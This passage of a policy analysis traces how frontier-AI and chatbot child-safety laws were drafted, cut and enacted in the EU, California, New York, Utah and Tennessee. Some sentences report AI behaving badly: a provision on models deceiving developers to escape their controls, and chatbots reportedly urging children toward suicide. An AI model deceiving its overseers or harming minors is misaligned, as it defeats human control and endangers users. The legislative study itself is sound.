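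For a system with other purposes, such as a general chatbot, the ban applies only if the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and producing the material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome that takes no significant technical modification. This avoids the capability standard that sank California's AB 1064, so a European company can offer a capable image generator as long as it takes adequate precautions. Users break the rule only if they set out to make the material.

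The ban partly restores what Parliament lost in 2023. Parliament's safeguards for foundation models would have applied to all content that breaks EU law, while the 2026 ban covers only two kinds. But a company that breaks an Article 5 ban can be fined up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for failing to reduce a systemic risk.

### What the Omnibus delayed and what it left alone

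The Omnibus delayed the high-risk duties for uses such as hiring and lending by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. It delayed the duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2, 2028.

Some of the Omnibus's concessions to industry were substantive, although The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* describes them all as procedural. Employers no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough; they only have to take measures to support their learning. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component and moved most rules for AI in machinery out of the Act and into separate legislation. More than forty civil-society groups had objected to the Omnibus, arguing that talk of simplification hid cuts in protection.

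The duties on general-purpose models barely changed. The regulation's introductory text describes no change to them for any developer. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51* keeps the $10^{25}$ threshold, although the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* notes that the figure is under review. The changes here concern supervision. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for more of the systems built on general-purpose models, and the Commission can no longer give a code of practice formal legal approval.

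The rules that legislators added during drafting took effect before most of the Act's original rules. One likely reason is that the high-risk duties are harder to put into practice. They apply to a huge number of companies, depend on unfinished standards and need a regulator in every member state. The systemic-risk duties apply to a small number of developers, which have a code of practice and a single regulator.

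### Why the additions succeeded

The AI Act was already in the legislative process when general-purpose AI became an issue, and it was unusually broad. It aimed to protect health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the economy, so rules for general-purpose models fitted without a new title or purpose. The Council decided to add them before ChatGPT was released, which supports this explanation. A broad bill makes an addition easier but does not protect it afterwards. Colorado's bill also covered many sectors, yet its much lighter duties on general-purpose models lasted only 22 days.

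Public attention explains the ban better than it explains the systemic-risk duties. Sexual deepfakes were a well-known problem throughout the Act's first three years of drafting, but legislators banned the tools only after the Grok scandal. Even then, the scandal might have achieved little without the Omnibus. Parliament and the Council can't introduce EU legislation themselves, so they would have had to wait for a new proposal from the Commission, and the original Act took more than three years.

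The Omnibus also had a deadline. Both institutions intended to adopt it by August 2, according to Parliament's announcement, reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. Without a new law by then, the high-risk duties would have started on schedule. Anyone who wanted the delay had a reason to finish quickly, and few legislators would have wanted to hold up the Omnibus by defending nudification apps. The ban may even have made the delay easier to support. The Commission put the ban in the headline of its announcement, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), although its proposal had not included one.

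Negotiators cut many of the duties Parliament had added in 2023, so the EU's procedure does not simply favor additions. Provisions fared best when the Council and Parliament both already supported them in some form. By late 2023 each had voted for duties on general-purpose AI, so negotiators mostly argued about which duties to impose. Deleting them all would have gone against both institutions' positions. In Colorado, by contrast, one chamber removed the duties on general-purpose AI before the other had considered the bill.

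Where the companies were based probably mattered too. Most developers of the largest models are American, so European legislators could regulate them with little harm to European employers. France and Germany, which had promising developers of their own, led the opposition. Italy joined them without having a comparable developer, so the wish to protect domestic companies can't fully explain the opposition.

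## Stand-alone catastrophic-risk bills: California and New York

European legislators put their rules for the most capable models into a much broader law. In California and New York, sponsors instead wrote separate bills explicitly to address catastrophic risk. Removing the catastrophic-risk provisions from such a bill would leave almost nothing, so opponents who can't defeat it have to weaken it. California's governor vetoed the strictest of these bills, SB 1047, in 2024. A much lighter one, SB 53, became law in 2025. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which was stricter than SB 53, and then replaced its text with a version very close to SB 53.

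### SB 1047 and its August amendments

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and more than $100 million to train. The harms it targeted included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a September 2025 hearing on the successor bill, summarizes SB 1047's main duties. A developer would have had to:

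- write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely, all before starting to train it;
- assess before release whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, and make reasonable efforts to prevent one;
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such a harm;
- hire an outside auditor to check that it was complying.

Companies renting out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers intended to train a covered model. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and started work on CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. If a model caused deaths, injuries or property damage, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offense. For the cheapest model the bill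 covered, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

Supporters thought a company should not be free to sell a model that its own tests showed could help someone make a pathogen. Opponents replied that nobody knew how to show in advance that a general-purpose model was safe, and that a court would decide what counted as an unreasonable risk only after something had gone wrong. They also worried about open-source models, because a developer can't control what others do with a model they have downloaded.

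In mid-August 2024 Wiener accepted amendments, including several that the frontier developer Anthropic had proposed. They replaced a planned new agency with a small board inside an existing one and dropped the criminal penalty for lying to the state. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, instead of the earlier text's "reasonable assurance". Companies that spent less than $10 million adapting someone else's model no longer counted as its developers.

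The biggest change was to enforcement. The attorney general could no longer seek penalties for careless safety practices unless they led to harm or an imminent threat, although the state could still ask a court to stop a dangerous activity. This weakened the incentive to comply, because a company that thinks a disaster is very unlikely has little reason to spend money avoiding the penalty for one.

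The concessions in the August amendments won cautious support from Anthropic, which told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI and the main technology trade groups still opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

### A veto about size

In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes at length, Newsom objected to regulating AI by model size. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for important decisions or with sensitive data. For example, a huge model that only answered questions about restaurant menus would have had the same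 duties as one that helped run a power grid.

France, Germany and Italy had made much the same argument about use ten months earlier, and it is just as weak here when the concern is severe misuse. Newsom had a stronger point about small models. A small model trained on biological data might be more dangerous in one respect than a chatbot that cost a hundred times as much. But that is a reason to cover more models, and it does little to justify no rules for the large ones.

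The size objection probably wasn't decisive. SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto, uses the same computation threshold, takes no account of how customers use a model, and reserves its main duties for companies with large revenues. The difference was that covered companies had to do less. Newsom may well have meant the objection sincerely and cared less about it in 2025, because a badly chosen threshold does less damage when the duties are light.

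Newsom also wrote in his veto message that California should adopt safety protocols and not wait for a catastrophe. He asked a group of experts to work out how. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, but the principles in the group's draft report were surprisingly close to the bill's, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). The final report of June 2025 favored incident reporting, whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and transparency about safety practices.

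### SB 53 grows in its second chamber

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, started much smaller. In spring 2025, it proposed to protect people at AI companies who reported severe risks and to revive CalCompute. According to MultiState, some AI safety advocates were disappointed that it had no reporting or audit requirements. Three Senate committees approved it with no votes against, and the full Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May.

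Three weeks after the experts published their final report, Wiener amended the bill in the Assembly to add transparency rules. Developers above the computation threshold would have to publish a safety and security protocol, publish a report with each new model, and tell the attorney general about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Companies could still decide how to manage catastrophic risk, but they would have to describe their methods and not mislead anyone about them. Wiener wrote on social media that the bill differed from SB 1047 in having "no liability."

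The Assembly's privacy committee then made the bill stricter, with Wiener's agreement, as described in its July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Starting in 2030, an independent auditor would check every year whether each developer had followed its own protocol. Companies would have to state the thresholds at which they considered a model dangerous, and report to the attorney general when a model first reached one. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to 50. One change loosened the bill by exempting developers with annual revenue of $100 million or less.

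Committee staff compared developers that assess themselves to students who grade their own exams. They accepted that few firms could yet audit a frontier developer competently, and chose 2030 to give such firms time to develop. They also argued that requiring audits would create a market for them, which seems plausible, since few auditors will train for the work unless developers have to buy it.

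Wiener had in effect used his own uncontroversial bill as a vehicle for the transparency rules. The Senate had approved a bill about whistleblowers and public computing, and when it returned in September with the transparency rules added, senators could only accept or reject them. The additions drew opposition. Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the July text outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and several technology associations opposed it unless it was amended. LegiScan records a final Assembly vote of 59 to 7. The Senate, which had passed the earlier version unanimously in May, approved the final one 29 to 8, with 21 votes needed.

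### SB 53 shrinks in September

Assembly members amended the bill on September 2 and again on September 5, about a week before the final votes. The table compares four texts, and the July column includes the privacy committee's changes.

| Dimension | SB 1047 as vetoed, 2024 | SB 53, May 2025 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage and similar harms | Severe risks from AI models | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | Same figures, but from a single incident; new exclusions |
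| AI systems | Models above the computation threshold that cost over $100 million | Very expensive foundation models | All foundation models made by a covered developer | Only models above the computation threshold, except in the whistleblower rules |
| Regulated parties | Developers and computing clusters | Developers | Developers with revenue over $100 million | Full duties above $500 million; basic duties for other frontier developers |
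| Duties | Safeguards, shutdown ability, audits, no release at unreasonable risk | No retaliation against whistleblowers | Published protocols and reports, incident reports, audits from 2030; whistleblower rules cover contractors | Published frameworks and summaries, incident reports; no audits; whistleblower rules cover only safety staff |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to 10 percent of training cost, then 30 percent | Mainly lawsuits by whistleblowers | Attorney general; maximum from $10,000 to $10 million, depending on the violation | Attorney general; up to $1 million |

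The cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million affected only developers that knowingly created a serious danger more than once. Under the July text, the maximum for a first such offense was already $1 million. For an unknowing violation that endangered nobody, such as publishing a report late, the maximum was $10,000, and a first-time offender had 30 days to fix the violation without paying. The enacted law has no such grace period, and its $1 million maximum covers every violation, although the amount must reflect the violation's seriousness. Minor offenders could therefore pay more than under the July text. Still, $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company with full duties, whereas the EU can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its revenue.

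The new revenue threshold also freed a developer with $300 million in revenue from the main duties, but one with $50 million, which the July text had exempted completely, gained a few. The smaller developer must publish basic facts about each model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These duties could be difficult to enforce, because the civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy from a database of AI policy documents.

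Incident reporting narrowed more than most summaries of the law suggest. The July text required a developer to report any theft of its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The enacted law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to tell California if a foreign government stole a model and kept it for later use. The enacted law also dropped the requirement to report when a model first reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds. Assessments of models that a developer uses only internally would have been public under the earlier text, but the state's emergency office now gets confidential summaries of them instead.

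One unusual duty survived in a narrower form. Developers must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Senator Scott Wiener's office called the requirement a world first.

Members made these changes so late that the official analysis of the final text was partly out of date. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) still includes a statement from Wiener's office that the attorney general can adjust which companies the bill covers. The September amendments had removed that power and instead required the Department of Technology to send recommendations to the legislature. A senator who relied on the statement would have thought the bill was more adaptable than it was.

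### Who asked for the cuts

The public record does not show who requested most of the changes. The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit news organization, asked the legislature for documents and received letters that companies and advocacy groups had sent to committees. The Senate Rules Committee withheld direct communications with Wiener's office under an exemption it could have chosen not to use. Wiener told a reporter that he couldn't recall the details, and his office later declined to name anyone. Lobbying reports would not settle the question either, because California requires companies to list the bills they lobbied on but not the amendments they wanted.

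Wiener and his allies gave a general public account of the negotiations. At the September 11 hearing, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener said he had worked intensively on the amendments with "stakeholders including the administration", meaning Newsom's. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led group that sponsored the bill, also said the last round of amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. Newsom had already vetoed Wiener's previous bill, so another veto was a credible threat even if his staff never mentioned it.

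Wiener's staff also acknowledged talks with TechNet and said Anthropic had provided technical assistance. Sunny Gandhi, another Encode official, told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about whistleblowers because they feared bad publicity and leaks of trade secrets.

The letters make it possible to compare requests with results. In July a coalition led by CalChamber had asked for several changes that appear in the enacted law:

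- the attorney general can't redefine which companies the law covers;
- a catastrophe has to come from a single incident, and information available elsewhere doesn't count;
- companies can use their existing model cards and include only summaries of their evaluations;
- an honest, reasonable mistake doesn't count as a false statement.

Such a match doesn't prove that the letter caused the change, but four matches on such specific points are unlikely to be a coincidence. The coalition lost on other points. It wanted 60 days to fix violations and got none. It wanted extortion and theft removed from the definition of catastrophic risk, but they remain. It also argued against basing the law on a developer's size, but legislators kept the revenue threshold and raised it to $500 million.

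The September amendments removed contractors from the bill's protections, which the main opposing coalition had not requested in its letter. In that letter, CalChamber objected to calling contractors "employees" because it feared this would cause legal confusion elsewhere, and it suggested a new term, "covered person", that would include both groups. Legislators instead adopted "covered employee" and excluded contractors from it. Someone may have asked for that exclusion privately.

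The letter doesn't mention audits because the coalition was responding to a version of the bill that didn't yet include them. The audit provisions were in the bill for only about seven weeks, and no public document shows who wanted them removed.

Despite these changes, CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association were still asking for more amendments on September 11. Anthropic was the only large developer to formally support the bill, which it praised for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047.

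### The RAISE Act passes, then changes

New York's legislators were working on their own bill, the RAISE Act, at the same time. They amended it on June 3 and June 9, 2025, and passed it on June 12 (Open States, 2025). In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the act as requiring outside audits and protecting whistleblowers, but the committee's footnote links to the June 3 draft. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), does neither. Legislators therefore probably cut both provisions on June 9, before the bill reached the governor.

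The remaining text was still much stricter than SB 53. A large developer had to put appropriate safeguards in place against critical harm and could not release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of it. It also had to record its safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and show state officials an almost unredacted copy of its safety protocol on request. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as they would have been under SB 1047 for a model that cost $100 million.

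The bill also addressed part of Newsom's complaint about small models by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output to give it similar abilities.

Legislators didn't send the bill to Governor Kathy Hochul until December 9. In the meantime, OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political committee funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, urged Hochul to bring the bill into line with SB 53, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Hochul then reportedly asked legislators to replace the bill's entire text with California's.

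Hochul signed the original text on December 19, the enactment date in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), after agreeing with legislators on what would replace it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill placed broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". The objection was fair, because the June text defines neither "unreasonable risk" nor "appropriate safeguards". Legislators could have defined both terms, but instead the duty to prevent harm became a duty to publish a plan. California answered a similar complaint about its chatbot bill by replacing a near-impossible standard with a duty to take reasonable measures.

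The chapter amendment, S 8828 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), repeals and replaces the entire article that the RAISE Act created. The law firm Orrick says in its *AI Law Center* (2026) update that the amendment matches what the governor's office set out at signing, so the December agreement seems to have held.

| Dimension | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | As amended in 2026 | Main differences from SB 53 |
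|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion | None |
| AI systems | Models above the computation threshold that cost over $100 million, and some distilled from them | Models above the computation threshold | No separate whistleblower rules for other models |
| Regulated parties | Developers that had spent over $100 million training frontier models | Full duties above $500 million in revenue; basic duties for other frontier developers | None |
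| Duties | Safeguards, no release at unreasonable risk, published protocol, detailed test records, incident reports in 72 hours | Published framework and reports, incident reports in 72 hours | California allows 15 days for most incidents and protects whistleblowers |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $10 million, then $30 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; a new state office can make rules | New York has a higher maximum for repeat violations and its own oversight office |

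The two states' frameworks and transparency reports are nearly identical, though the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls them identical. New York asks developers to describe their practices "in detail", a phrase California's enacted text leaves out. New York's new office also has to agree to any unusual schedule for reporting on internal models, while a developer in California can set such a schedule itself.

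AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* puts the penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the June version. New York also adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so its shorter, 72-hour reporting deadline is of limited use because few events trigger it. The theft of a model, for example, no longer does until somebody is hurt.

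The New York sponsors kept the short deadline and the higher maximum penalty for repeat violations, and they gained an office with the power to make rules, which the June bill had lacked. But they lost the release ban, the safeguards and the detailed test records. The San Francisco Public Press, writing in December before S 8828 was public, was therefore too generous in crediting them with preserving the bill's stronger accountability and liability provisions. If the new office uses its power well, New York's law could still become meaningfully stricter than California's.

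Hochul signed S 8828 on March 27, 2026. The original act was due to take effect around March 19, 90 days after it became law. The strict version was therefore probably in force for about a week, too short a time to learn how it would have worked. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### A hollow law or a realistic one

Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that had supported an early draft of SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that the law would be "nowhere near good enough" if California never passed another on AI safety. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, was unhappy that the law protected so few people. Both groups are on the official list of supporters from September, but the committee's staff warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The list is therefore weak evidence of support for the final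 text.

Critics are right that the cuts made each other worse. Without audits, the state will depend mostly on insiders to report that a company has broken its own safety framework, but SB 53 as enacted protects only employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical incidents. Suppose a developer hires an outside tester to find out whether its model can help make a pathogen, and then hides the results. The July text would have protected the tester from retaliation by the developer for telling the attorney general, but the enacted law does not.

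The law's text in AGORA protects a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The danger must be very large, but nobody has to have been hurt, and the employee doesn't have to turn out to be right. The San Francisco Public Press therefore goes too far when it reports that the law doesn't protect warnings made before harm occurs, apart from accurate predictions of a catastrophe. Covered employees can also report violations of the law itself. Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report that an employer is breaking the law. The July text already allowed trade-secret redactions, which the newspaper lists among the ways the law was weakened.

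The sponsors argue that a modest law is worth more than a vetoed one. Wiener called SB 53 "light touch" and told the September hearing that companies had already promised to take most of these steps. Making the promises binding has some value. Anthropic warned the committee in a letter that without the law, competition could tempt developers to scale back their safety programs. A large developer now faces a penalty if it ignores its own framework. But it can also weaken the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the state could do little to stop it.

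Good evidence suggests that the strictest versions could not have become law. One governor vetoed a bill with a release ban, and another reportedly threatened to veto one unless legislators replaced it. The evidence that SB 53 needed all of its September cuts to become law is much weaker. The July text had no release ban or liability for harm, Newsom's own experts had recommended outside evaluation, and the audits were more than four years away. A year later, Newsom signed a chatbot law with mandatory audits, so he was willing to accept them, at least for harms to children.

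The cuts also had effects outside California. Once SB 53 was law, companies could ask Hochul for text that a large Democratic state had already adopted, and she could present the change to the RAISE Act as consistency between states. Legislators elsewhere also borrowed from SB 53, some for bills that were also about children. This supports the sponsors' case as well as the critics', because Hochul might have vetoed the RAISE Act without a California law to copy.

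Neither state's law contains child-safety duties, yet child-safety groups backed California's SB 53. Common Sense Media supported it in July, and Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action and California's main labor federation had joined by September. These groups supported SB 53 even though it was not a package bill, but doing so may also have been easier because it imposed no requirements on them.

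The sponsors of both bills talked about children when discussing them. When an Assembly member asked Wiener to describe the worst that could happen, he mentioned weapons and attacks on the electric grid, then said that models had tried to get children to kill themselves, though he conceded that this might not fall within the bill's definitions. In New York, Gounardes presented a bill about disasters that kill 100 people by asking parents whether they would let their child ride in a car without seatbelts (*Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025).

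## Child safety and catastrophic risk in one state bill: Utah, Tennessee and Connecticut

In 2026, legislators in Utah and Tennessee took much of the language on frontier developers from SB 53 and the RAISE Act and added parallel duties to protect children from chatbots. Connecticut put a small part of that language into a long bill about online safety, which was the only one of the three states' bills to become law.

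Republicans control the legislatures of Utah and Tennessee, and Democrats control Connecticut's. A bill about catastrophic risk alone would probably have had trouble passing in the two Republican states, so they are good places to check whether a child-safety framing helps.

### Utah's two plans

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored Utah's HB 286. Its first substitute, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), would have required frontier developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million to write, publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks. Those that ran a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan.

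The two plans have nearly the same contents. In both, the developer describes how it applies recognized standards, assesses and reduces the risk, uses outside assessors, responds to incidents and makes sure staff follow the plan. The public safety plan also covers the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the protection of model weights and the risks from models used only inside the company. The bill would have required developers to publish a summary of the relevant assessments before releasing a new model, and to report safety incidents of either kind to a state office within 15 days.

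The bill sets the same catastrophic-risk threshold as California. It defines a child safety risk as a material and foreseeable risk that a chatbot will behave toward a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. The bill would have required companies to plan for that risk but still let them offer minors a chatbot capable of such behavior, which California's vetoed AB 1064 would have prohibited.

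Parts of the bill were stricter than California's SB 53 as enacted. A developer would have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody was hurt, as SB 53 had required before its September amendments. The whistleblower rules covered every employee of a frontier developer, while SB 53 protects only certain safety staff. The maximum penalties, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, match New York's. A large developer could have been fined for publishing a plan late. KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm* says the fines applied to violations that caused harm or went outside "defined ethical guardrails", but the bill's text has no such conditions.

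There is a reasonable case for addressing child safety and catastrophic risk in one bill. The companies that train the largest models also run the most popular chatbots, and much of the work of testing a model and recording its failures is the same for both risks. Fiefia connected the two on the House floor with the story of Adam, a teenager who used a chatbot to learn how to end his life. In remarks quoted in Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House*, Fiefia said the company had rushed the product out to beat a competitor and "didn't follow their own safety protocols". If that is what went wrong, a law that makes companies publish and follow their protocols would address the problem directly, and it would also apply to a protocol on biological weapons.

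Combining child safety and catastrophic risk in one bill left a gap in the child-safety provisions. Only large frontier developers had to write plans, so a smaller company could have offered a companion chatbot to millions of teenagers without writing one. A bill that started from harm to children would more naturally have covered any company whose chatbot many children use.

### "Unfixable"

A House committee approved HB 286 unanimously. On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Axios' *Scoop*, which first reported the letter, also quoted an unnamed source who said that White House officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

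Days later, during the floor debate, House Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to "circle" the bill, which in Utah means postponing it while leaving it on the calendar. The House did not return to it before the session ended on March 6.

The letter gave no reason beyond the administration's "AI Agenda". President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws had made an exception for child safety, so the frontier provisions were probably the main problem. House Speaker Mike Schultz made a similar distinction, telling the Deseret News that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids" and that legislators needed more time on the rest. Cullimore objected that the bill was meant to shape a widely applicable technology, while Utah's earlier AI laws had responded to particular products.

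The leaders had an obvious interest in giving reasons other than pressure from Washington. But Cullimore's objection is consistent with the laws he had sponsored before. Margaret Busse, who heads the state department that includes the AI office, also said that the state should regulate how companies deploy AI but not how they develop it. The White House may have strengthened doubts that some Utah Republicans already had.

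The White House letter probably had some effect, since a committee had approved the bill unanimously and leaders then shelved it within days. But the letter opposed the whole bill and didn't ask Fiefia to remove the public safety plan. If it had, he could have cut that plan and tested whether the child protection plan would pass without it.

The child-safety half brought the bill some allies. After the White House intervened, Jennie DeSerio, who grew up in Utah, and eight other parents whose children had died or been harmed after heavy use of AI-driven platforms wrote to the governor and legislative leaders asking them to reconsider. They called HB 286 "one of the most important AI safety bills in the country". DeSerio's son Mason died by suicide in 2022 after TikTok recommended him a stream of videos about suicide. HB 286 would not have covered that kind of recommendation system, so she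 was supporting protections against risks other than the one her family had faced. Leaders did not change their minds, although a January poll had found wide support for the bill's contents.

### Tennessee's bill before April

Deputy Speaker Jason Zachary sponsored Tennessee's HB 1898, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act, and the Senate considered an identical bill, SB 2171. The detailed March summary in LegiList's *HB 1898* (2026) shows that the two bills closely followed Utah's. They had the same pair of plans, the same deadlines for reporting incidents and the same comparison between a chatbot and a person.

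Tennessee's drafters addressed the gap in Utah's child-safety rules by also regulating "large chatbot providers", which didn't have to be frontier developers. The term covered any company that, with its affiliates, had at least $25 million in annual revenue and ran a chatbot likely to attract minors, with a million monthly users. The maximum penalty for these providers was $50,000 per violation, compared with $1 million and then $3 million for large frontier developers.

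According to LegiList's summary, though, the drafters kept a definition that undid some of this. A "child safety risk" still had to come from a frontier developer's model in a chatbot that the same developer operated. A companion-chatbot company that trained no frontier models would have had to publish a plan for managing child safety risks, but it could have argued that it had none under the bill's definition.

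Combining child safety and catastrophic risk had not lost the bill any House committee votes by March. Three panels approved it by 7 to 0, 20 to 0 and 11 to 0, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). Zachary told the Commerce Committee that it dealt with catastrophic risk from frontier models and with chatbots' effects on minors, according to the summary in Citizen Portal's *Tennessee committee advances AI‑safety bill requiring disclosures, AG reporting for major models* (2026).

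### The trade groups' objections

Technology trade groups wrote to legislators in April. NetChoice (2026), which represents large internet companies, argued that the public safety plans, catastrophic-risk disclosures and penalties for frontier developers fell "well outside any child safety exception" in the executive order. It warned that the Justice Department might sue Tennessee over them. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit, told a state advisory council that the bill did fit within the exceptions because it focused on child safety and transparency and did not tell companies how to build models.

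This disagreement matters for sponsors who combine the two subjects. If an exception for child safety protects everything in a bill that mentions children, a sponsor gains a lot by adding a child protection plan to a frontier bill. If it protects only the sections about children, the frontier sections are as exposed as they would be alone, and they give opponents a reason to attack the rest of the bill. NetChoice's narrower reading is more natural, because the exception would mean very little if any bill could qualify by adding a page about minors.

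NetChoice also made a First Amendment argument that applied to both halves of the bill, so removing the frontier provisions would not have answered it. NetChoice said that a plan describing how a company judges a risk is a statement of opinion, and that courts are wary of laws that force companies to publish opinions.

Some of NetChoice's other claims were wrong. It said that a Nashville start-up with a dozen employees and $3 million in funding would have to hire auditors and write catastrophic-risk assessments, but a company that size would have been far below both revenue thresholds. It also described "third-party audits" as compulsory, but the bill called for companies to describe how they used third parties to assess risks.

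The Computer and Communications Industry Association complained in its letter *HB 1898* (2026) that Tennessee's bill relied on outdated ideas of catastrophic risk that California and New York had since revised. That was partly true. The bill, like Utah's, required developers to report a stolen model even if nobody was hurt, a duty that California and New York had dropped. But its basic definition of catastrophic risk was very close to the one California enacted.

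CCIA also objected to the child-safety half. It argued that companies mostly build parental controls and similar features into finished products, so rules aimed at the underlying model come too early. The plans in LegiList's summary concern models inside chatbots that the public already uses or soon will, which weakens this argument.

### What Tennessee cut

In early April, Senator Ken Yeager presented a late amendment to SB 2171 that reduced the bill to child safety rules for large consumer chatbots, according to Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026). When asked whether the bill was consistent with federal policy, the sponsor said the White House had suggested narrowing it. The committee adopted the amendment and advanced the bill 6 to 3.

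StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) also reports, citing Doris, that the White House reviewed the bill, but it describes a narrower definition of catastrophic risk, which implies that the frontier provisions were still there. It lists the revenue thresholds, the minimum of a million users and an exemption for academic research among the provisions that narrowed the bill.

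Those features can't be what changed in April, because LegiList's March summary already includes them. Citizen Portal's article is not a strong source by itself, because it is an AI-generated summary of a hearing and carries a warning that it may contain errors. But its details are consistent with each other, and the only penalty it mentions is $50,000 per violation, which had been the figure for chatbot providers. The frontier provisions were therefore probably removed, although StateScoop's account leaves some doubt.

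The House seems to have made the same change. On April 16 it adopted Zachary's third amendment by 92 votes to 1. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists this amendment under draft number 17065. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists the Senate amendment posted on April 10 under the same number, so the two chambers were evidently working from the same text.

The table compares the March version with the April amendment as Citizen Portal describes it.

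| Dimension | March 2026 | April amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Catastrophic risk; death, injury or severe emotional distress in minors | Child safety only |
| AI systems | Frontier models; chatbots with a million monthly users that minors are likely to use | Consumer chatbots with over a million users |
| Regulated parties | Frontier developers, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue; chatbot providers above $25 million | Chatbot providers above $25 million |
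| Duties | Public safety plan, risk summaries, reports on internal use and critical incidents; child safety plan, risk summaries and incident reports | Child safety plan, risk summaries and incident reports |
| Enforcement | Attorney general; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large frontier developers; up to $50,000 for chatbot providers | Attorney general; up to $50,000 |

The child-safety terms hardly changed. Companies still had to publish a plan, summarize their assessments before using a new model and report incidents within 15 days. But StateScoop mentions more specific protections for minors and exclusions for chatbots in video games and customer service, which may have been real changes to the child-safety half of the bill.

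Under both the March version and the April amendment, a company that met equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents would have complied with Tennessee's. CCIA's letter describes a stronger clause that would have voided the entire state law once Congress enacted an AI framework. The association still opposed the bill, arguing that companies would bear the costs until then.

### The end in the Senate

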